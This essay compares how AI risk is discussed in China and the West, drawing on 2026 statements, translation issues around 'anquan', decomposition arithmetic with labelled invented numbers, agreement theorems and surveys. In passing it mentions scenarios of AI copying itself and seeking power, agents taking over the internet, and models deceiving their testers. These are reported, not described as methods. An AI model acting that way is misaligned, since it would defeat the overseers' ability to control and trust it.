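# Why AI risk is discussed differently in China and the West: unequal spread of ideas or real disagreement

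## How does talk of AI risk differ between China and the West, and what might explain it?

AI risk discourse is what people publicly say and write about the harms AI may cause, which may differ from what they privately believe. It differs between China and the West, which here means mainly the English-language debate in the United States and Britain. English speakers argue a lot about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Chinese speakers mention it less and put social stability, misuse and the controllability of AI first. One explanation is that the arguments behind the Western debate have not reached Chinese audiences as widely. Another is that informed people in both places know the arguments but judge them differently.

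Public statements in September 2026 showed the contrast. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on making models do only what their designers intend, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to MercoPress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI "could kill us all"* (2026). Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and xAI said they agreed. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI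 governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

### What differs

Amodei lists the risks as loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. The day after his essay appeared, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published a list of six principal risks, which did not include extinction. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) highlights one of the six, a threat to the security of the country's political regime. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), reports that Chen's top concern was damage to social stability through deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", with cyberthreats second. Both men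 warn of cyberattacks, but Amodei's worst case is AI systems that nobody can stop, while Chen's is people using AI to destabilize society.

Chinese official writing does discuss human extinction, but not prominently. In September 2024 a group working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued an AI safety framework that included a scenario in which a future AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a later expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle of preventing loss of control, which the drafters added in 2025, was meant to guard against threats to human survival. By contrast, Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology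 hedge fund, sees more similarity than difference in the safety issues themselves, but told the news agency AFP, in a report in Hürriyet Daily News, that they "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China".

The people who lead the discussion of AI risk also differ. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that technology executives often dominate the US policy debate, while in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and business leaders show less appetite for shaping public argument. The pattern held in 2026, when senior executives in China's AI sector had generally not called for a slowdown, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which draws on Bloomberg. The West also has campaigners, such as the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 organised an open letter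 calling for a six-month pause on the largest models.

Talk of AI risk also differs in urgency. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet. Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing, told AFP that the Chinese government sees AI as more like electricity or the automobile, hugely useful and manageable through regulation. In *How China Thinks About AI*, an interview with Thompson (2026), Sheehan traced this to different starting points. Americans, Sheehan said, fit every new result and every accident into a story about whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) is close. In Sheehan's view, China's political leaders have not spent years being drawn towards the conclusion that it is close, so they interpret the same events without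 it.

### Neither side is uniform

Some of this contrast comes from comparing different kinds of speakers. A researcher who has just quit a company will sound more alarmed than a foreign ministry spokesperson in any country. Comparing heads of government and their officials gives a quite different picture. On the Monday of Guo's remark, President Donald Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", which put him further from Amodei's position than the Chinese foreign ministry was. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* also reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks overblown.

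Chinese and Western views also look more alike when one compares scientists with scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner and perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a 2023 paper with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper warned that unchecked AI could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Another co-author was Xue Lan, who chaired an expert committee on AI governance for China's science ministry. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 pause letter, though he later said it was better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*.

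Even a single Chinese official can express both sides of the contrast. The day after the "fear-mongering" remark, Guo called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported the statement at length. President Xi Jinping had already included human control over AI in China's governance principles in October 2023.

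The difference to explain, then, is how prominently and urgently AI risk is discussed. Tse went further, telling Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. That may well be right about experts, but it doesn't cover what the wider public in either country believes or what political leaders do.

### One word for safety and security

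Vocabulary complicates the comparison. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English speakers who work on AI use for different things. In English, "AI safety" usually suggests accidents and loss of control, while "security" suggests hackers, spies and hostile states. A Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean either, and may also mean policing political content.

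All of these senses occur in official texts with "safety" in their English titles. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft national standard, deals partly with cybersecurity. But according to a note above Georgetown University's English translation, it mostly aims to stop AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. The same two Chinese characters are translated as "safety" in the framework's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. The framework opens with automated cyberattacks, then calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, in which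 AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, because it might take the technology beyond human foresight and control. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), officials released the framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, where a Western reader would not expect an AI safety document to appear.

This one word can make two people appear to agree when they may not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*. The English version promised "AI safety and security" and included red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model with hostile questions to find its faults. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Alex Colville's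 *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) compares the pledge with the final version of the national standard, which Chinese regulators released three months later. Ten of the 17 signatories had helped write the standard, which also requires red-teaming, with a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. But the list of 31 risks that the questions must cover begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. An American engineer and a Chinese engineer could therefore agree on "red-teaming for safety" while one is thinking of a model that escapes its operators' control and the other of a model that makes politically unacceptable statements about Taiwan.

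Colville's evidence shows that the pledge *could* mean this, but not that the signatories meant only this, and Colville grants that the companies have their own varying internal benchmarks. Sheehan gives an example that points the other way. In a July 2024 document, the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, while censorship of AI content came up elsewhere. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had large-scale public dangers in mind, though not necessarily runaway AI.

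The ambiguity can also create apparent disagreement. Chinese policy advisers like to repeat a Party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Someone who took *anquan* to mean "safety" here would think the speaker opposed AI safety, when the speaker may only mean that a technologically weak country is vulnerable.

*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is a better word to search for, and Chinese officials now use it often, but it can refer to much milder problems than a machine competing with humanity for power. In rules from May 2026, for example, regulators list "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and ask that developers be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

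### Two explanations and two confounders

The diffusion explanation holds that the two discourses differ because arguments, texts and commentators have reached the two publics unequally. As an illustration, Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, found only six mainland Chinese articles about *Superintelligence Strategy*, an American essay on how states might deter one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. (Duff's larger finding is that such essays reach Chinese technology readers rather well, which makes trouble for any simple version of this explanation.)

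According to the disagreement explanation, AI risk is discussed differently in China and the West because people who know the same arguments judge the risk, or its priority, differently. Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, argued in a 2021 paper he co-wrote that a self-improving general AI would by default end in catastrophe. In 2024 he described such AI as a distant possibility. He knew the argument, so ignorance of it cannot explain his calm. Priority matters here as much as probability, since a minister who thinks loss of control quite possible can still treat deepfakes as more urgent.

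Both explanations can be true, of different people. Gao may disagree with Amodei, while most Chinese newspaper readers have never encountered a serious version of the argument. The same is true of most newspaper readers in Ohio, so how ideas spread within each country is also part of the question.

Two other factors make it hard to tell whether the difference comes from unequal spread of ideas or real disagreement. Either factor could limit public discussion of extinction in China even if the arguments were as well known there as in the West and people in both places judged them the same way.

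The expression gap is the difference between what people believe and what they are willing or allowed to say in public. According to Logogram, Chinese experts will generally not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position. Coxon alleges a gap in the United States too, saying that executives who soften their language for the press privately admit that they fear extinction. When someone says nothing about AI risk, an outsider can't tell whether they have never heard the argument, reject it, or think it unwise to mention.

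Source discounting means giving an argument less weight because of who makes it and what they may gain. Chinese readers had an obvious reason to discount Amodei's essay. The same text asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and editorial writers at the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Americans also discount sources, and Coxon seems to have expected this, insisting that the warning was no marketing stunt and telling the news site Axios about leaving before any Anthropic shares had vested. Source discounting is easy to mistake for disagreement, because the person has heard the warning and rejected it. But someone who rejects Amodei's argument because it comes from him has not judged the argument itself, and might accept it from Yao.

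### Why the answer matters

If the ideas have simply not spread, translation, visits and joint conferences should narrow the gap fairly cheaply. If judgements differ, these would not help. Gao, for example, would not be persuaded by reading the case for catastrophe again. The two sides would have to argue about the specific points on which they disagree, or agree on safeguards that make sense under both views. If the confounder is source discounting, changing the messenger would help. If it is an expression gap, officials and scientists already agree more in private than their public statements suggest.

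Policy already rests on guesses about how China discusses AI risk. Thompson describes a common argument in American discussions of AI safety, that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, China won't, and so the United States can't. The third step of Amodei's plan, global coordination, requires China's cooperation. In June 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing of his "suspicion" that there is "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks, and said his main worry was that the United States would move too slowly. Logogram calls the assumption that China has no such conversation "quite silly" and cites speeches and articles on AI risk from China. Most are in Chinese, and many were delivered to exclusively Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad.

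## What would unequal spread of ideas predict, and what would real disagreement predict?

The diffusion and disagreement explanations differ over which number is lower in China. Consider the share of people who say publicly that AI might end in catastrophe. It depends on exposure (how many people have met the argument in a form that conveys it) and on response (how far the argument moves those who meet it). Some people worry without ever having met it, perhaps because of films or because they fear for their jobs. And some worried people keep quiet. As a formula:

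*share voicing concern = share of the concerned who speak × (concern without exposure + exposure × response)*

Unequal spread predicts that people in China and the West differ in how much they have encountered ideas about AI risk, while real disagreement predicts that people who know the ideas respond to them differently. An expression gap would mean that a smaller share of the people who are concerned say so publicly. Source discounting, in which people give an argument less weight because of who makes it, is harder to distinguish from real disagreement because both make people who hear the argument less likely to accept it.

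### Splitting the gap

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition splits a gap between two groups into a part due to different exposure and a part due to different response. Evelyn Kitagawa published the original version in 1955. It could show how much of the difference between two groups' death rates came from one group being older. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version for wage gaps in 1973. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the methods give identical answers when the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory factor is a set of categories. Both conditions hold here, because the outcome is whether people are concerned and the factor is whether they have met the argument. The calculation also needs only group percentages, which helps when a survey organisation publishes nothing else.

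Here is an example with invented numbers. In the West, 80% of people have come across the argument. Half of them are concerned, as are 10% of everyone else, so 42% of the population is concerned (40% plus 2%). In China, 30% have come across the argument. Of these, 40% are concerned, as are 10% of everyone else, so 19% of the population is concerned (12% plus 7%), which is 23 points lower than in the West.

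Meeting the argument raises concern by 40 points in the West and by 30 in China, so the mean effect is 35 points. Exposure differs by 50 points, and 0.5 × 0.35 gives 17.5 points of the gap. Response differs by 10 points and mean exposure is 55%, so 0.1 × 0.55 gives the remaining 5.5 points. About three quarters of this imaginary gap therefore comes from exposure. (If people who had never met the argument were more worried in one country than in the other, that would add a third part.)

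Taking the mean of the two countries is a convention, and other choices suit other questions. Suppose a campaign raised Chinese exposure to 80% and changed nothing else. Concern in China would rise to 34%, closing 15 points of the gap rather than 17.5, because Chinese readers in the example respond less than the average. The 15-point figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to pay for translations into Chinese. If Western exposure fell to 30% instead, the gap would shrink by 20 points. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, make the general point that different interventions call for different weights.

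Now suppose that only half of the concerned people in China speak publicly, while everyone concerned in the West does. Visible concern in China falls from 19% to 9.5%, and the visible gap grows to 32.5 points. An analyst who treated public statements as beliefs would find 20% concern among Chinese people who know the argument and 5% among the rest. Using the same arithmetic as before, the analyst would attribute 13.75 points of the gap to exposure, 13.75 to response and 5 to lower concern among people who had never met the argument. The response part would more than double even though beliefs had not changed.

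A loose measure of exposure distorts the result even more. Suppose a survey asks only whether people have *heard* that AI might destroy humanity. In China 60% say yes, but half of them have seen only a headline and are no more concerned than people who have heard nothing. The survey would then find 25% concern among the "exposed" Chinese, only 15 points above the rest. With the Western numbers unchanged, the decomposition now attributes 5.5 points to exposure and 17.5 to response. This is the exact reverse of the true split, because the survey counts people who never encountered the argument as people who encountered it and were not concerned.

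Real applications have this problem too. In *Decomposing mental health inequities*, Herrera, Migali and Mateus (2026) used the method to study why ethnic minority women in Britain have worse mental health than other adults, and how much of the gap comes from worse living conditions rather than greater vulnerability to the same conditions. Even with more than 290,000 survey observations, the share of the gap explained by measured characteristics ranged from 38% to 91%, depending on how they set up the analysis. They also warn that the unexplained part includes whatever the survey failed to measure. A study of AI risk would have to be at least as careful, since it is much harder to measure whether someone has understood an argument about loss of control than whether they own a home.

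### What each explanation predicts

The formula implies different results in several comparisons researchers could make. The last column of the table lists how an expression gap or source discounting could mislead them.

| Comparison | Unequal spread predicts | Disagreement predicts | How a confounder could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who know the arguments equally well | The gap nearly disappears | The gap remains | Silence or distrust keeps it open |
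| Both countries over time | The gap narrows as the arguments reach more Chinese readers | Chinese concern levels off below Western concern | Looser limits on speech look like spreading ideas |
| Chinese readers before and after a translation | Readers become more concerned | Readers understand the argument and stay calm | Distrust of the author looks like disagreement |
| Researchers who move between countries | Concern rises among those who move to the West and persists among those who move to China | Neither group changes much | Movers adapt what they say to their hosts |
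| Anonymous answers | Many Chinese respondents have no view | Many reject the argument and can say why | Distrust can still pass for rejection |

Comparing equally informed people seems the most direct test, but people who know more don't always agree more. A standard theory in political science, John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model of 1992, has the same two steps as the formula. According to *Testing the RAS Model*, a person first receives a message or doesn't, depending mainly on how closely they follow politics, and then accepts it or doesn't. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) found that American voters' opinions in 2008 lined up most strongly along party lines among the best informed. Among the top quarter on political knowledge, 89% of those who wanted to stay in Iraq did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to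 pull out. The two questions have little to do with each other, so it seems unlikely that all these people reasoned their way to both answers. Zaller thinks it more likely that they took cues from leaders they trusted, though he concedes that such data cannot rule out independent reasoning.

If the same thing happens with AI, the views of well-informed people in Beijing and San Francisco could differ more than those of badly informed people, because well-informed people know better what their own side thinks. Much of this apparent disagreement would come from trust and distrust.

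Researchers who move offer a more useful test than the table suggests, because they still remember the arguments they heard before moving. If exposure is what matters, a Chinese researcher who goes to California should become more worried, and an American who goes to Beijing should stay worried. If there is an expression gap instead, both would change what they say on arrival and change back when they return home. The test's weakness is that researchers choose to move, and someone already worried about AI may look for a job where colleagues share the worry.

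Changes over time are harder to interpret. Chinese experts rarely contradict Party guidelines in public, so a single new guideline might lead them to voice, within a few weeks, worries they had held for years. Anyone counting articles would see a rise and might conclude that a new idea was spreading. Only answers the experts gave in private before the change could show that they had been worried all along.

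Anonymous surveys mainly help measure the expression gap. If Chinese respondents reported twice as much concern when nobody could identify them, their reluctance to speak openly would explain much of the visible difference between China and the West. If their answers didn't change, the researcher would still have to ask why they were unconcerned, to learn whether they rejected the arguments about AI risk or were unfamiliar with them.

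Both confounders mostly look like disagreement, so a quick reading of public statements will tend to overestimate it. The exception is that people may hide having read a politically sensitive text, in which case a survey would underestimate exposure and make the diffusion explanation look stronger than it is.

### Can informed people keep disagreeing?

Suppose a researcher had dealt with all of these problems and found Chinese and Western experts who knew the same arguments, spoke freely and still disagreed. A theorem limits what could explain their disagreement. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people must agree on how likely something is if they had the same prior beliefs (the probabilities they assigned before seeing any evidence) and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows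 that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin. Two people consider every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers. Each can then work out what the other saw, so both move to 1/2. If each had tossed the coin several times, without knowing how often the other had tossed it, one exchange might not be enough. But the theorem implies that if they kept announcing their revised numbers, the numbers would eventually match.

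The same reasoning applies to AI risk. Suppose a researcher in Beijing puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and one in San Francisco puts it at 20% (again, invented numbers). Each estimate is evidence for the other researcher, because it reflects what the person who made it has read, seen and worked out. If the two started from the same assumptions and trust each other's honesty and reasoning, they should keep adjusting their estimates until they agree. If they talk at length and still disagree, either they started from different assumptions or at least one of them distrusts the other.

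This standard is very demanding. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Aaronson imagines Alice, who thinks there is a 90% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Bob, who thinks the chance is 5%. Once Alice has told Bob her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90% on average, which hardly anyone expects when arguing with a colleague.

Two sides can know each other's views and still disagree if one is unsure whether the other knows its view. Aumann describes two people who put the chance of an event at 1/2 and 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but they keep their different estimates because one of them is unsure whether the other knows. Chinese and Western experts could easily be in this position. A scientist in Beijing may have read Amodei's essay, and Amodei may have read speeches by Chinese scientists, without either knowing that the other has done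 so. Translating texts in both directions therefore isn't a full exchange of views, though face-to-face talks come closer to one.

Lack of time and imperfect common knowledge are both weak explanations for continued disagreement. Aaronson shows that people can get close to agreement without telling each other everything they know, because the amount they must exchange depends on how close they want to get, not on how much they know. Real people never reach perfect common knowledge, especially through interpreters, but Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that near-common knowledge still limits how far apart two people's probabilities can be, and they extend their results to noisy communication. Poor translation can leave some difference, but it can't easily explain a large one between people who have talked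 for years.

The assumption of shared priors is much easier to doubt. Aumann noted that some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily". This might be evidence that their priors differ, but he did not think it settled the matter, since people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic bias. An American may think that Chinese experts are sincere but underrate the danger because their government wants growth. A Chinese expert may likewise think that sincere employees of American AI companies overrate it because the people around them discuss it so often.

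China and the West could watch the same AI systems for a long time and still disagree about the risk. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that shared evidence can fail to produce agreement if people are even slightly unsure what it means. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere suggests faulty instruments. Reports of AI models deceiving their testers could work similarly. After fifty reports, one reader may be convinced that the models are dangerous, while another suspects that the testers have become good at provoking deception. In the paper's model, two people's beliefs can also converge for a long time and then diverge again, so a few years of convergence between China and the West would not prove that the disagreement was over.

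The theorem also covers only probabilities, not priorities. It does not apply to whole populations, because most of their members have never spoken to each other. It is most useful for small groups of experts who meet repeatedly.

### Why both explanations can be true

In the invented example, Chinese people have encountered the argument less often and also respond to it somewhat less, so both explanations apply. But the two are less separate than they appear in the arithmetic, because people partly choose what they are exposed to.

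A Chinese publisher who expects readers to find a book about extinction far-fetched may not buy the rights, and a reader who finds the idea silly will not click on the article. A survey would record both cases as low exposure, although the cause is a judgement about the argument, or at least about its summary. There is a parallel in Eastern Europe, where Western knowledge flowed much more strongly into the Baltic and satellite countries than into the Soviet ones after Communism collapsed. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, cite this finding by Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin as a sign that demand for the knowledge differed.

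People's choice to seek out an argument also distorts measurements of how they respond to it. Suppose that in both countries, meeting the argument would raise concern from 10% to 60% among the receptive half of people and from 10% to 20% among the other half. In each country, 40% of people meet it. In the West, all of them are receptive because they went looking for it, while in China it reaches people at random. Concern would then be 30% in the West and 22% in China, an 8-point gap even though exposure and average response are the same in both countries. Yu and Elwert call this part of a gap "selection", and earlier versions of the decomposition did not include it. A researcher who compared only informed people would find 60% concern in the West and 40% in China, and would probably report a disagreement that does not exist.

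Exposure to ideas also affects how people judge them. Aaronson asks where different priors come from and considers careers, friends and even kindergarten teachers. Each of these is an experience, so two people may have had the same prior before it. A "different starting assumption" about AI can therefore result from earlier exposure. An engineer who has spent ten years among people who expect superintelligence will find a new argument for it more plausible than an equally clever engineer who first hears of superintelligence at forty. The two now disagree because ideas spread unequally. The order in which people meet ideas may matter too. A Chinese reader who first encounters the extinction argument in an essay that also asks for chip restrictions may distrust the argument later, even when a Chinese scientist makes it.

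The practical value of more translation depends largely on whether interest can change. If low exposure in China simply reflects a settled lack of interest, most new translations will go unread, and the 15 points expected from wider exposure in the example will not appear. Chen and Yang's experiment with students in Beijing gives some reason to think that interest can change. Free access to blocked foreign news had little effect on what the students read, but a few months of encouragement led them to read more of it, and the habit lasted.

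## What do surveys show about beliefs in China and the West?

Several large surveys have found that people in China are much more optimistic about AI than people in the United States or Britain. The best-known figures, 69% in China against 35% in the United States, are about the benefits and risks of AI in everyday use. Pollsters have hardly asked people in China whether AI could end in human extinction, so it is far less clear whether they are also less likely to think it could.

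### Benefits and risks in everyday life

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, at least 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. In China, 69% said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 37% in both Britain and Germany and 35% in the United States. Only 10% of Chinese respondents thought the risks were greater, according to a summary of the results for China (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025).

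The researchers asked how the benefits compared with the risks "for you personally". They randomly assigned each respondent one of four topics: AI that generates text and images, AI that helps doctors diagnose patients, AI that helps managers hire staff, or AI in general. Many respondents were therefore judging a specific use, such as medical diagnosis. Someone who finds chatbots useful but fears that a later system will kill everyone could truthfully answer that the benefits are greater for them personally.

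The polling company Ipsos asks a similar question every year, though it relates even less directly to extinction. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In the 2026 edition, 85% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with 44% in Western Europe and 38% in the United States, according to Malay Mail (2026).

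This difference in optimism about AI predates the current argument about extinction. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, cite Ipsos figures from January 2022 of 78% for China and 35% for the United States. That was ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than a year before the open letter calling for a pause, so few newspaper readers in either country can have read a serious argument that AI could cause human extinction. The gap has since grown only from 43 points to 47, so the unequal spread of the extinction argument can hardly be the main reason Chinese people are more optimistic about AI in general.

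In late 2022 the Melbourne team ran an earlier survey in 17 countries, in which worry about AI averaged 2.6 on a five-point scale in China, the United States and Britain. Two years later it had risen to 3.0 in the United States and 2.9 in Britain but fallen to 2.4 in China, the only one of the 17 countries where it fell.

This only partly fits the diffusion explanation. The Western debate about extinction grew louder in 2023, between the two surveys, but worry also rose in Brazil, Japan and South Korea, which were not central to that debate, and respondents may have been thinking of jobs or deepfakes. The surveys do not show why China differed from the other 16 countries. Chinese people may have heard fewer warnings, or they may have found the technology useful.

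### More hope, and only slightly less fear

Gillespie and colleagues also asked about benefits and risks separately, again on five-point scales. Chinese respondents rated the benefits they expected at 3.7 on average, and Americans at 3.1. Average concern about risks was 3.1 in China and 3.4 in the US, so the two countries differ about twice as much over benefits as over risks. Even in China, which had the lowest share of the 47 countries, 67% of people were at least moderately concerned about the risks. The list of 13 risks included cyberattacks, misinformation and environmental damage, but not extinction. The closest item to loss of control was "system failure".

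Much smaller studies point the same way. For *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) recruited 60 people in China and 52 in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but they also considered risk. Their overall judgments were related about equally to perceived risk and perceived benefit (coefficients of −0.46 and 0.48), whereas the Germans' judgments were about twice as strongly related to benefit as to risk (0.72 and −0.34). Both groups were small convenience samples, but Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison of the same two countries by Sindermann and colleagues, who found that the Chinese participants accepted AI more readily but did not fear it less.

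Confidence in the authorities may explain part of the optimism. In the Melbourne survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought existing safeguards were sufficient, although 63% also said AI needed regulation. Americans rated their safeguards at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.2 in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data about AI, reports that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in any country surveyed. Two people with the same opinion of the technology could answer differently about its benefits and risks if only one of them trusts the authorities to manage it competently.

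China's optimism is also less unusual than a comparison with the United States suggests. Nigeria came first in the Melbourne survey, with 74% saying that benefits outweighed risks. The figure was 50% across the 17 countries that the researchers class as emerging economies, including China, and 38% across the advanced ones. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI. Explaining Chinese optimism by the Chinese language or Chinese politics would not account for the optimism in Nigeria, where English is the official language.

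### What students in Beijing thought about extinction

In April 2024, Corvino and Li polled 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China, on questions about AI that included extinction. They recruited the students through student-only online forums. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

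Corvino and Li took much of their questionnaire from American polls, especially one that the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran in April 2023 with 2,444 adults, so some of the answers can be compared. The American figures in the table are those they cite, and come from Rethink Priorities except where the table names YouGov, a polling company.

| Question | Students in Beijing, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
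|---|---|---|
| AI as a cause of human extinction, ranked against other threats | Last | Last |
| AI as a threat to the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought extinction by AI very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
| Pausing large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against |
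| Worry about AI in daily life | 49% little or none | 72% little or none |
| Government regulation of AI | 85% for | 70% for |

The students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. The Americans also put AI last, so the ranking does not show that the Chinese students were unusually unconcerned. The students were also more worried about AI in daily life than American adults were.

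The second row of the table is the best evidence of a real difference in belief, but the two surveys it compares asked different questions. Corvino and Li asked how worried the students were that AI could threaten the human race, then reported the answers as agreement or disagreement. YouGov asked how likely extinction was. Some people think a disaster is fairly likely but don't worry about it, so the two questions could produce different numbers even in one country. The time frame may matter too. Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the next 10 or 50 years and got lower estimates than YouGov, which left the date open.

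Corvino and Li also asked the same students which risks of AI concerned them most. Surveillance and loss of privacy was the most common first choice, at 27%, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. A student can think without contradiction that AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and that extinction is among the worst things AI might cause. But existential risk was a listed option, and people may choose an option they would not have thought of themselves.

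### What AI researchers fear

AI researchers are in one way a better group to compare than the public, because most of them have probably come across the extinction argument. In the best-known poll of AI researchers, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Half of those surveyed put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more.

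Critics objected to the questions and the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, from early 2024, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who had declined to take part, complained that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Others pointed out that organisations that promote concern about existential risk had funded AI Impacts. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, answered that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them.

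In March 2026, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues renewed the criticism in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They argue that asking experts for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey of 4,260 respondents, from the summer of 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. Only 3% of answers named existential risk, and 4% concerned the closely related worry of alignment and control. However, their survey is also open to selection bias, since its response rate was only 7.6%, compared with roughly 14% for AI Impacts.

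The two results are compatible. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about criminals using AI, because that is already happening. Likewise, if Western pollsters ask how probable extinction is and Chinese pollsters ask which risks matter most, the two populations will seem to disagree even if they would answer each question alike.

Neither headline figure separates researchers in China from those in the West. O'Donovan and colleagues don't break down worries by country, and a breakdown would be of little use. About 300 respondents, or roughly 8% of those who named a country, worked in China, and at the overall rate only about ten of them would have named existential risk. The questionnaire was also available only in English, so the respondents in China were probably those who follow English-language debates most closely. Any difference in exposure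 would be hardest to find among them.

The Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, run by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields on a related question. According to Corvino and Li, 76% of participants thought "strong AI", which covers both human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, but most did not expect it before 2050. Someone who expects strong AI that late can accept the argument for extinction risk in principle without finding it urgent, much as Gao Wen appeared to do in 2024. The survey was done in 2023 or earlier, and progress since then may have led respondents to expect strong AI considerably sooner.

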